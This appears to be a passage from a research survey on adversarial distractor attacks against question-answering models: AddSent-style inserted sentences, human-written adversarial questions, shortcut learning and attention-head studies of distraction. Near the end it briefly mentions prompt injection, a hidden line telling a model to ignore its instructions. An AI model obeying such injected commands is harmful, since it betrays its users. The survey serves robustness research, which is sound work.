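The experiment used four models, each trained with and without attacked examples. The one-step model reads the question once, while the two-step model can focus on a different part of the question at each step. A second version of each also learned to mark the sentences containing the evidence. The table gives exact-match scores on ordinary and attacked HotpotQA.

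| Model | Ordinary training: ordinary / attacked | Adversarial training: ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 / 26.67 | 41.55 / 37.65 |
| One-step, marks evidence | 43.12 / 34.00 | 45.12 / 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 / 34.71 | 45.71 / 40.72 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.41 / 32.30 | 47.08 / 46.87 |

Adversarial training closed 70% of the gap for the basic one-step model and 46% for the basic two-step model. It closed slightly more than the whole gap for both models that marked evidence, and also raised their ordinary accuracy. Marking evidence may lead a model to check the connection between documents, and the fake document lacks that connection.

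Jiang and Bansal also tested the defence with eight fake documents for each answer document instead of the four used in training, and the basic one-step model's score fell from 37.65 to 34.14. All their tests used HotpotQA, so they do not show whether the defence would work on another dataset. *Ask to Understand* (2022) later used the attacked HotpotQA to compare a new model with an older one, but did not test the defence on other passages.

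### AddSentDiverse-style training and attacks on another dataset

Wang and Bansal tested their AddSentDiverse models only on SQuAD. None of the studies described so far trained a model on AddSentDiverse and then attacked it on a different dataset, though two came close.

In an appendix, Maharana and Bansal attacked NewsQA passages and compared RoBERTa trained on ordinary SQuAD with their best SQuAD model for NewsQA. Both policies they had found for NewsQA include AddSentDiverse.

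| Attack on NewsQA | Ordinary SQuAD training, F1 | Searched policy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse | 42.39 | 49.54 |
| PerturbAnswer | 39.95 | 45.52 |
| Both | 35.08 | 43.63 |

They conclude that robustness "easily generalizes to a different domain", but part of the improvement is ordinary accuracy. The undefended model scored 48.36 on the same development questions without an attack, and AddSentDiverse lowered its score by 6.0 points. Under attack, the defended model scored 7.2 points higher than the undefended one, but between 1.4 and 2.2 points of that gain would have appeared on ordinary questions too, depending on which of the two policies they used. The defence still reduced the drop caused by the attack from 6.0 points to about one or less.

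The attacked questions came from the development set that had guided the search. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because the search rewarded ordinary accuracy, and BayesAugment's gain in ordinary accuracy was larger on the untouched test questions than on the development set. But the policy was still chosen for NewsQA, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than if the equal mixture, or AddSentDiverse alone, had produced it.

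Rosenthal and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the attacked training examples without any search on MLQA. Training on English distractors closed 49% of the gap when the test distractor was in the passage's language and 79% when it was in English. Training on translated passages and distractors in all seven languages closed 94% of the gap when the test distractor was in the passage's language. They report conflicting scores for this second model on distractors in other languages, so only the 94% figure is safe to use.

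Training also gave some protection against a different kind of distractor. A model trained on English examples whose distractors contained no fake answer closed 28% of the gap on distractors that did contain one, again in the passage's language.

Rosenthal and colleagues' most damaging attack is less informative. It keeps the names in the question and supplies a fake answer, so the distractor answers the question falsely. One passage credits a library mural to the artist Millard Sheets, and the inserted sentence credits it to an artist from the National Declassification Center. Rosenthal and colleagues defend the attack by showing that people could nearly always pick out the inserted sentence. This shows that the sentence looks out of place, but the passage still contains two conflicting answers, so the example isn't valid by Jia and Liang's standard.

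MLQA is also a fairly small change of dataset, since its designers modelled it on SQuAD. Passages in other languages are a real change for a model trained in English, but the style of question and the type of article are similar. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report how well the defended models resisted the same attack on SQuAD itself, so the 49% on MLQA could mean either that a weak defence kept most of its protection or that a strong one lost half.

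## Training on questions written by people to fool a model

Programs wrote nearly all the distractors described so far, and a model trained on a program's sentences may learn only the patterns that program produces. People should be able to supply more variety. In model-in-the-loop (or adversarial) data collection, a person reads a passage, tries to write a question about it that a model will get wrong, and immediately sees the model's answer. Nobody adds text to the passage, so the difficulty has to come from the question. Researchers then train new models on these questions.

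### Three datasets collected against three models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three datasets this way, using passages from SQuAD. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the correct answer, and the model then gave its own answer. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again. The researchers kept only the questions that beat the model.

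They ran the process separately against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each trained on SQuAD. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. Later papers call the combined dataset AdversarialQA. Workers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time.

The questions rely much less on matching words than SQuAD's do. Bartolo and colleagues classified 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those in the BiDAF set. The difference was partly by design, since the interface advised workers to avoid the paragraph's words.

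To see what models could learn from these questions, the researchers trained each model on 10,000 questions from a single source and tested it on questions from every source. The control was 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
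| BERT | BiDAF set | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| BERT | BERT set | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa set | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa set from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself raised it only slightly more, to 41.0. RoBERTa must therefore have learned more from the training than how to avoid one model's particular errors.

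BiDAF learned almost nothing from the same data. After training on questions that had fooled it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind, compared with 15.7 after training on the SQuAD control. Adding the BiDAF set to all of SQuAD raised its score only from 21.3 to 24.4. Yet BiDAF's score on AddSent had doubled when Jia and Liang trained it on AddSent examples. AddSent's distractors probably gave BiDAF an easy cue to learn that the human-written questions lacked.

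RoBERTa scored worse on ordinary SQuAD questions when its training questions had been written to fool a stronger model, with its score falling from 82.8 to as low as 72.1. Including all of SQuAD in the training data eliminated this drop. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on ordinary questions when the training data also included questions written to fool RoBERTa, and 86.3 when it did not. Adding those questions also raised its score on questions of the same kind from 26.7 to 45.9.

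Bartolo and colleagues also tested the models on two datasets outside SQuAD. RoBERTa trained on the BiDAF set scored 55.4 on DROP, which has many questions that require comparisons, and 66.9 on Natural Questions. The control scored 39.4 and 62.8. They concluded that models trained on such data generalise well to ordinary questions, but that the benefit shrinks as the model in the loop gets stronger.

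### Assigning the writers at random

The SQuAD control matched the number of questions and the passages, but not the people who wrote the questions. SQuAD's workers wrote their questions in an earlier project, while the writers of the new questions had passed a screening test and followed different instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, even without a model in the loop.

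Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this problem by recruiting all the writers from one pool and assigning them to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large, and a third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions on each. The 741 writers produced more than 150,000 questions.

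Because writers were assigned at random, the groups should differ in skill or effort only by chance, and any systematic difference in their questions must come from what the experimenters did differently. Besides working with a model, writers in the two adversarial groups earned an extra 15 cents for every question that fooled it, which could double their pay. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's feedback on their writing from the effect of the bonus.

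Kaushik and colleagues also matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, they built three training sets as follows:

- The "fooled" set took those three questions.
- The "attempted" set took three at random from the five that the same group had written, whether or not they fooled BERT.
- The standard set took three at random from the group without a model.

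Each BERT training set had about 11,300 questions. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa-large, again averaged over ten runs. The first three tests are from *Beat the AI*, and the rest are from MRQA.

| Test | Standard | Attempted | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF set | 55.0 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| BERT set | 32.1 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa set | 23.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Natural Questions | 61.7 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
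| SQuAD | 82.2 | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| NewsQA | 61.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| SearchQA | 33.0 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Average of all 12 MRQA datasets | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |

Models trained on the adversarial questions did better on tests that other people had written to fool a model, but usually worse on other tests. RoBERTa trained on standard questions beat RoBERTa trained on the fooled set on 11 of the 12 MRQA datasets. The exception was DROP, which was also collected with a model in the loop.

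The advantage on adversarial tests was less consistent for other models. BERT trained on the fooled set scored 39.1 on the BiDAF set, compared with 43.8 after standard training. ELECTRA did not clearly benefit from training on questions written to fool it.

*Beat the AI* reached a more favourable conclusion about outside datasets, but the only ones it tested were DROP and Natural Questions. These are two of the three MRQA datasets on which RoBERTa did better when trained on Kaushik and colleagues' attempted set than on standard questions, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions.

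Adding the new questions to the 23,100 from Natural Questions used to train the original models didn't reverse the result. RoBERTa's average over the 12 datasets was 59.1 with the original data alone. Adding standard questions raised it to 61.4 and adding attempted ones raised it to 60.3, but adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 55.8.

The questions that fooled the model were the worst training data. Kaushik and colleagues infer that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Another likely reason is that keeping only the questions a model gets wrong leaves a larger share of bad questions. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which has no single clear answer. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so more like it probably remained.

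### A general skill or a list of weaknesses

Training on questions written to fool one model also helps another, which is the best evidence that such data teaches a general skill. But after training on SQuAD, BERT scored about as badly as RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, so the two models evidently share many weaknesses. Training on questions that exploit one model's weaknesses would therefore help the other even if neither acquired a general skill.

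Gaps in SQuAD don't fully explain this overlap. The BERT model in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment was trained on Natural Questions, yet training on questions written to fool it still improved RoBERTa's performance on tests built to fool models trained on SQuAD.

The mix of questions is the best evidence on the other side. Kaushik and colleagues' standard development set contained 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 103 in the attempted set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 7 in the standard set and 18 in the attempted set needed numerical reasoning. A model trained on the writers' questions gets more practice at what BERT did badly and less at what BERT did well, which fits the large gain on DROP and the losses on several other datasets.

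On balance, the randomised results suggest that training on these questions mainly changes which questions a model answers well. It does more than correct one model's errors, but it doesn't improve reading in general.

Collecting questions against stronger models could change these results, because writers would have fewer easy weaknesses to exploit. In *Beat the AI*, though, stronger models also led to questions less like ordinary ones. Repeated rounds of collection might help too, because writers would have to look for different weaknesses in each new model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares many small rounds of collection with and without a model, but it studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) describes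 a question-writing interface built on large language models and leaves models that keep changing during collection to future work.

### Generating adversarial questions automatically

Writing questions that fool a model is slow and expensive. Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, therefore trained a program to imitate the people who had written AdversarialQA. It works in four steps:

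1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use a model to pick out spans that could be answers, and drop those it has little confidence in.
3. Have BART, a model that generates text, write a question for each remaining span. BART had learned from AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions.
4. Give the question to six question-answering models. If at least five find the intended answer, keep it. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, use theirs as the label. Discard the rest.

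A small matched comparison by Bartolo and colleagues (2021) shows what the adversarial examples contribute. They trained one question generator on 10,000 SQuAD questions and another on the 10,000 from the BiDAF set, then trained RoBERTa on 87,598 questions from each. The second generator's questions gave a higher F1 on the RoBERTa set (32.5 against 22.3) but a slightly lower one on SQuAD (80.4 against 82.6), the same trade-off as with questions written by people.

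For the main experiment, they trained RoBERTa-large on 314,811 synthetic questions about SQuAD passages, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Another version also used 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. Besides the usual tests, they ran a trial in which workers were randomly assigned to models and wrote new questions to try to fool them. An expert checked every question that seemed to fool a model. Each row in the table adds to the training data of the row above.

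| Training data | F1 on the RoBERTa set | New questions that fooled the model | Answers changed by a random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| AdversarialQA added | 53.1 | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Synthetic questions on SQuAD passages added | 58.0 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Synthetic questions on other passages added | 57.8 | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Training on AdversarialQA doubled the score on the RoBERTa set, but people fooled the model only slightly less often. The RoBERTa set consists entirely of questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa got wrong, so it exaggerates progress on those weaknesses. The workers in the trial could look for other weaknesses, which made the trial an adaptive attack.

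The synthetic questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model. They also improved scores on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 points on SearchQA. Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report no significant drop on the other three, but the model trained on the most synthetic data scored 65.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 70.8 for the one trained on none. They did not train a model on an equal number of synthetic questions in SQuAD's ordinary style, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of extra training.

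### What this implies for inserted text

The main experiments in these three papers don't test the models on AddSent-style distractors. The evidence on insertion attacks is therefore indirect.

The test closest to AddSent, in the table's last column, adds a random sentence to the passage and counts how often the model's answer changes. Training on AdversarialQA made no real difference to this rate. The synthetic questions cut it by more than half, but they also cut the rate from 12.8% to 7.0% in a test that swaps two letters in the question. Those models seem to have become less sensitive to small changes in general, whereas AddSent exploits overstability.

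Some questions written by people exploit misleading text already in the passage. One passage in the trial gives the length of the Rhine as 1,230 kilometres, then corrects this to 1,232. When asked for the correct length, the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA answered 1,230. Practice with such questions might teach a model to check details that an AddSent distractor gets wrong. Tran and colleagues found some protection of this sort after training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, although people wrote those without testing them against a model.

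Training on these questions may still give little protection against inserted text. The writers avoided the passage's wording, so few of their questions closely match any sentence in it, whether or not that sentence contains the answer. In SQuAD, a sentence that closely matches the question usually does contain the answer. A model trained on both datasets could learn to rely on word overlap only when there is a close match, and would then still be fooled by an inserted one. Running AddSent on models trained with and without AdversarialQA would test this directly.

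## Studies of which cues a model relies on

A model that scores higher under attack may rely less on the superficial cue that the attack exploits, or it may have learned to recognise and skip distractors while answering every other question as before. Wang and Bansal attributed the failure of ordinary AddSent training to the second possibility, saying that such training lets models "learn superficial clues regarding what is a 'distractor' and subsequently ignore it". AddSentDiverse removes two such clues, the distractor's position and its fake answer, but a model could still use others.

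A model that recognises distractors is protected only against the kinds it recognises, but one that relies less on word overlap should resist any attack that exploits word overlap.

Both explanations predict a higher score on attacked passages, but they differ on passages with no inserted text. In about a quarter of SQuAD questions, the sentence most similar to the question doesn't contain the answer. A model that has learned from distractors to rely less on word overlap should do better on these questions, while one that has only learned to recognise distractors should not, because there are none to recognise. Wang and Bansal report only an overall score for ordinary passages, which drops slightly and could hide a gain on these questions. None of the studies described so far reports a distractor-trained model's scores on them separately.

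### Fine-tuning on a few attacked examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails a challenge dataset, meaning a test built to expose a weakness. They take a model trained on the original dataset, train it further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, and test it again on both datasets. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **The gap closes.** The model does about as well on the challenge as on the original test, and its original score holds. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could easily learn what was missing.
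- **Neither score changes.** The model has a weakness that a little exposure doesn't cure.
- **The original score falls**, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains a superficial cue that the other lacks.

Fine-tuning had three different outcomes. In tests on natural language inference, adding "and true is true" to the second of the two statements confused the models, but fine-tuning one of them on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap between its original and altered test scores without harming the original score. Fine-tuning on misspelled words changed little. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for the same model but lowered its original score. The model probably did not learn arithmetic, since three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" are enough to get 82% of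 that test right.

Training on 400 examples from Adversarial SQuAD, the published set of AddSent examples, closed more than 60% of the gap between BiDAF's scores on ordinary and adversarial SQuAD, but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu, Schwartz and Smith suspect that the models learned to avoid the last sentence, where the distractor always appeared.

That explanation is plausible, but the training recipe probably also contributed to the loss. BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on ordinary passages when Jia and Liang trained it on attacked and ordinary examples together. Here the additional training used only attacked passages, in which the last sentence never holds the answer, so training did not penalise ignoring last sentences. For each number of examples, the researchers also reported the learning rate that gave the best challenge score, which may have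 favoured settings that changed the model more. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that the original analysis gave only limited insight into question answering and proposes changes to the method for that task.

Even when the gap closes, the method doesn't show whether the model relies less on a cue or has learned to recognise the distractors. A model can learn from 100 examples to ignore "and true is true" but still rely on word overlap everywhere else.

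Researchers could still use the method to study two narrower questions about diversified training. Repeating the experiment with AddSentDiverse examples would show whether the distractors' fixed position caused the drop in performance on ordinary SQuAD. Researchers could also fine-tune a model already trained on AddSentDiverse on a few distractors of another kind, such as copies of the answer sentence with the answer deleted. Rapid improvement would suggest that the model's earlier training data lacked variety. Liu, Schwartz and Smith ran neither experiment, since they started from undefended models and used only AddSent's distractors.

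### Training data with every answer in one place

A more direct approach is to teach a model a known superficial cue, confirm that it relies on the cue, and then try to remove that reliance. Ko and colleagues did this with sentence position by training BERT only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. When they cut each training passage down to that sentence, so that BERT no longer had to choose between sentences, its F1 rose from 37.5 to 81.2. The biased questions therefore contained enough information for BERT to learn the task.

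They then tried to remove the bias without changing the passages. The table gives BERT's F1 on test questions with answers in the first sentence, on those with answers elsewhere, and on all questions.

| Remedy | First sentence | Elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Random position numbers | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Entropy regularisation | 86.2 | 15.7 | 40.0 |
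| Bias product | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned mixing | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

BERT receives a number for each word's position, and the random-position remedy replaces these with random numbers in ascending order. Entropy regularisation encourages the model to keep equal amounts of information about words throughout the passage. The last two remedies give the model a bonus during training for choosing words where answers usually occur:

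p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g log bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's own probability for word i, log bᵢ is the bonus for that word's position, and g sets the bonus's strength. Training uses the combined probability p̂ᵢ, but at test time the model answers from pᵢ alone. Because the bonus already accounts for position, the model can reduce its training error only by learning other cues.

The bias product fixes g at 1, whereas in learned mixing the model sets g for each example. This made such a difference because it changed the size of the bonus. Ko and colleagues set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest. With g = 1, the bonus makes a first-sentence word only about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word elsewhere, which is far too little when every answer in the training data is in the first sentence. The learned g averaged 7.42, which multiplies the relative probability by about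 1,700, so learning the position itself would have improved the model's training performance much less.

Learned mixing also raised BERT's F1 from 43.1 to 80.4 when all the training answers were in the second sentence. On NewsQA, with only first-sentence answers in training, it raised F1 from 28.0 to 44.5, still well below the 69.9 that BERT reached with all of the training data. It made almost no difference when BERT was trained on all of SQuAD. It lowered BiDAF's score by about six points on questions with answers in the first sentence, but raised its overall score from 27.9 to 62.8.

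This design can show whether a model relies on a cue that the researchers have thought of. Wang and Bansal similarly changed the distractor's position between training and testing, but they didn't report scores by the position of the correct answer. Those scores would show whether a model trained with the distractor at the end had also become worse at finding real answers there. Learned mixing, with a bonus for every sentence except the last, might even fix ordinary AddSent training. None of the studies described so far tests this, and it wouldn't stop a model from relying on AddSent's characteristic wording without a separate bonus for that.

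### Varying the share of questions a shortcut can answer

A shortcut is a way of answering that uses a superficial cue instead of the passage's meaning. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that models learn shortcuts because shortcuts work on too many of the training questions. To test this, they made an easy and a hard version of several thousand SQuAD questions. A model can answer the easy version with a shortcut, but it must recognise a paraphrase to answer the hard one.

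In their first dataset, the shortcut is to choose the only name or date of the right type. They reworded each question by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, and kept the new wording only if it shared few words with the sentence containing the answer. One question asks who was named the most influential music girl, and the passage mentions both Beyoncé, the correct answer, and Lisa. The easy version deletes the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person left to choose.

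In the second dataset, the shortcut is word matching. The hard version replaces the answer sentence with a paraphrase, and the easy version contains both the paraphrase and the original.

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on each dataset, raising the share of easy versions from 0 to 90%, and repeated each run five times. On the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions fell from 69 to 55 as the share rose, while its F1 on easy ones stayed fairly steady. BERT showed the same pattern, as did both models on the second dataset. BiDAF could therefore learn to recognise these paraphrases, but learned less well when most training questions didn't require it.

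Shortcuts were also quicker to learn. On the first dataset, BERT reached 90 F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. When the researchers blocked part of its last layer, BERT needed 96 of the layer's units to reach 91 F1 on the easy versions and 384 on the hard ones. When 90% of the training questions were easy, BiDAF's score on easy test questions rose quickly to about 85. After that, its score on hard ones barely moved for 800 steps. Lai and colleagues think gradient descent finds the shortcut first because doing so reduces the average error fastest, and that too few errors then remain to make the model learn anything harder.

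Pairing the questions keeps the topic, question and answer the same, which is an advantage over comparing different questions. The two passages still differ in length, so the control is imperfect. The researchers also checked 36 answerable hard questions by hand and found that six didn't need the paraphrase.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, used unaltered questions and compared three shortcuts:

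- Position: take the answer from the first sentence.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: take the only name, date or other entity of the right type.

Shinoda and colleagues used fixed rules to sort questions by which of three shortcuts (answer position, word matching and type matching) could answer them. They trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that all three shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions that only one or none could answer. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models scored highest throughout training on questions that only position could answer. They also scored higher on questions that only word matching or only type matching could answer than on questions that no shortcut could, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

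To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, the researchers trained a model on a small part of the data, used it to predict the answers in the next part, and repeated this with larger and larger parts. They then added up the number of bits needed to correct its predictions:

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer)

An easy shortcut gives a low total because the model soon predicts the answers well. On questions from Natural Questions that only one shortcut could answer, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits for position, 12.2 for word matching and 11.8 for type matching. The differences on SQuAD were much smaller, and word matching was easier than position for RoBERTa (3.7 kilobits against 4.2). Position is therefore usually the easiest of the three. This fits with the observation that models trained on AddSent seem to learn where the distractor is placed.

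Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied, from 0 to 100%, the share that a given shortcut couldn't answer. When 70% of the training questions had answers outside the first sentence, BERT did equally well on questions with answers inside and outside it. SQuAD's training set is already close to that level, at about 68%.

BERT kept doing better on questions that word matching or type matching could answer than on questions they couldn't, with almost every mixture of training questions. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mixture isn't enough to remove these shortcuts. This may be too strong, because questions with several plausible answers in the passage could be harder even for a model that uses no shortcuts. Equal scores on the two groups of questions are a doubtful target unless the groups are equally difficult.

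The result nevertheless casts some doubt on a favourable reading of AddSentDiverse. Attacked passages made up only 20% of Wang and Bansal's training data, yet training on them closed about 80% of the gap under attack. Ordinary counterexamples to word matching didn't remove the advantage of word matching even when they made up nearly all of the training data. One possible reason is that a model can learn to recognise the style of generated distractors, which ordinary misleading sentences don't share. The comparison is loose because the models, amounts of data and measures of success all differ, but it is some evidence for this explanation.

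Both sets of questions would make good tests for a model trained on AddSentDiverse. In Lai and colleagues' first dataset, the competing names are already in the Wikipedia passage, so recognising generated sentences would not help. Shinoda and colleagues' rules could divide SQuAD's ordinary test questions in the same way. If the training made the model rely less on matching, its score should rise on the questions where matching fails. Neither paper reports such a test. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) complain of a lack of public challenge sets, which may partly explain why such comparisons are rare.

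### Selecting evidence before answering

A correct answer under attack doesn't show how the model handled the distractor. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models in which part of this process is visible. One component, the selector, picks sentences as evidence, and a second component answers from those sentences alone. A distractor can mislead the second component only if the selector picks it, so the researchers could count how often the selector did so.

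The models were trained on ordinary data and attacked on five datasets. The attack on SQuAD was AddOneSent, with the distractor placed at the start or end of the passage, and the two results were averaged. VIB and SPECTRA train a selector without labels showing which sentences are evidence.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD, F1 | Attacked, F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reading the whole passage | 87.2 | 59.1 | 28.1 |
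| VIB | 77.1 | 56.5 | 20.6 |
| SPECTRA | 65.5 | 45.5 | 20.0 |
| VIB taught to select the answer sentence | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the selecting models as generally more robust on four of the five datasets, including SQuAD, because their scores usually fell by fewer points under attack. This is misleading for SQuAD, where all the selecting models scored lower under attack than ordinary BERT, and VIB and SPECTRA lost fewer points only because they started lower. Selecting did help on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim. VIB's accuracy there was 82.6% under attack, compared with 77.9% for BERT.

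The poor result on SQuAD may be partly because the selectors kept 70% of the sentences. That is about four sentences in a six-sentence passage that includes the distractor, so the distractor had a good chance of being kept. Training VIB to select the answer sentence didn't help. It then nearly always selected that sentence but still lost 30 points, so it must often have kept the distractor too. The distractor's position also mattered. VIB without this training scored 40.9 when the distractor came first and 72.1 when it came last.

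Chen and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences at random places in each training passage and taught the selector to reject them. On FEVER, VIB then selected the distractor in 9% of attacked examples, down from 56%. Its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, with almost no change on ordinary passages. On MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages, accuracy under attack rose from 63.6% to 65.5%. Chen and colleagues report no results for this training on SQuAD.

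The training sentences had nothing to do with the claims, whereas the test distractors copied the claims' wording, so learning to recognise distractors can work against attacks other than the one used in training. But FEVER's distractors, such as a sentence about Jason Bourne in a passage about Jennifer Lopez, also look out of place. A selector that rejects sentences about subjects new to the passage would catch both kinds, but might miss a distractor about someone the passage already mentions.

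*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that, in tests on film reviews and MultiRC, adversarial training to make a model's answers more robust did not significantly improve the robustness of the evidence the model selected.

An experiment could train a sentence-selecting model on AddSentDiverse's distractors and examine which sentences it selects with and without an attack. If the model learned only to recognise distractors, it should reject them but still favour the sentences most like the question in ordinary passages. Chen and colleagues' random insertions come closest to this experiment, but they measured the effect on attacked passages, not the preference for question-like sentences in ordinary ones.

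### Tracing distractors inside a model

Researchers can also look for a cue's influence in a model's internal computations. Ko and colleagues measured how much information about each word's identity remained in BERT's last layer. In the model trained on first-sentence answers, much more of this information remained for the first few words than for later ones, and the model's answers depended more heavily on it.

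More recent work studies language models that continue a prompt instead of selecting a span. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and several Llama models assign a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The probability often rose ten- to a hundredfold, though usually from a very low starting point. They traced this effect to 3–10% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Switching these heads off made the models behave much as they did without the distracting text.

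Copying doesn't explain all of the harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant sentences in front of prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". For this prompt, a sentence about computer simulations lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 2.3, almost as much as the false claim that the capital is Munich (2.6). They identified attention heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and gave less support to the correct answer. Most of this loss came from the heads drawing less on the question.

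Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of useful passages. The heads that retrieve useful information were mostly different ones. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) studies retrieval heads of this kind and reports that increasing their attention to relevant text can reduce distraction.

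These results don't carry over directly to AddSent. Kukreja and colleagues deliberately used text that had nothing in common with the question and offered no rival answer, while an AddSent distractor overlaps with the question and offers a rival answer. They tested general-purpose models with no special training on distractors, so the experiments can't show what such training changes.

The same methods could compare a model before and after training on AddSentDiverse. If the trained model relies less on word overlap, the attention heads that match the question's words to the passage should influence its answers less, even in ordinary passages. If it has instead learned to recognise distractors, those heads might work as before while others suppress the inserted sentence. Switching off the suppressing heads should then make the model vulnerable again, which would be much stronger evidence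 that it recognises distractors than its score on passages containing them.

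## Experiments on language models given distracting passages

Most of the models described so far only marked the answer in a passage. A general language model instead receives a question and some text in its prompt and writes the answer in its own words. The text may come from the user or from a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Using a retrieval system this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

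Errors are harder to trace in free-text answers. When BiDAF failed under AddSent, Jia and Liang could check whether the chosen span lay in the distractor. But a language model may use a number from a distractor in a calculation and write a wrong answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

A distractor can also be a whole passage. If the search fails to find the passage with the answer, the model has to answer from what it learned in training or respond that it can't answer.

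A model can also answer some questions from memory. It can say that Normandy is in France without using the passage, so a high score under attack doesn't show that it read the passage well. Testers can check for this by asking the questions without the passage. AddSent's examples have also been public since 2017, so they could be in recent models' training data.

Distractors also need to be distinguished from inserted commands, such as a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions, because a model might resist one and not the other. A distractor misleads the model about the evidence, while a command exploits its training to follow instructions. At least one large experiment mixes the two.

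### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, the task is to find Jessica's current age, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. They added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which does not change the answer of 24.

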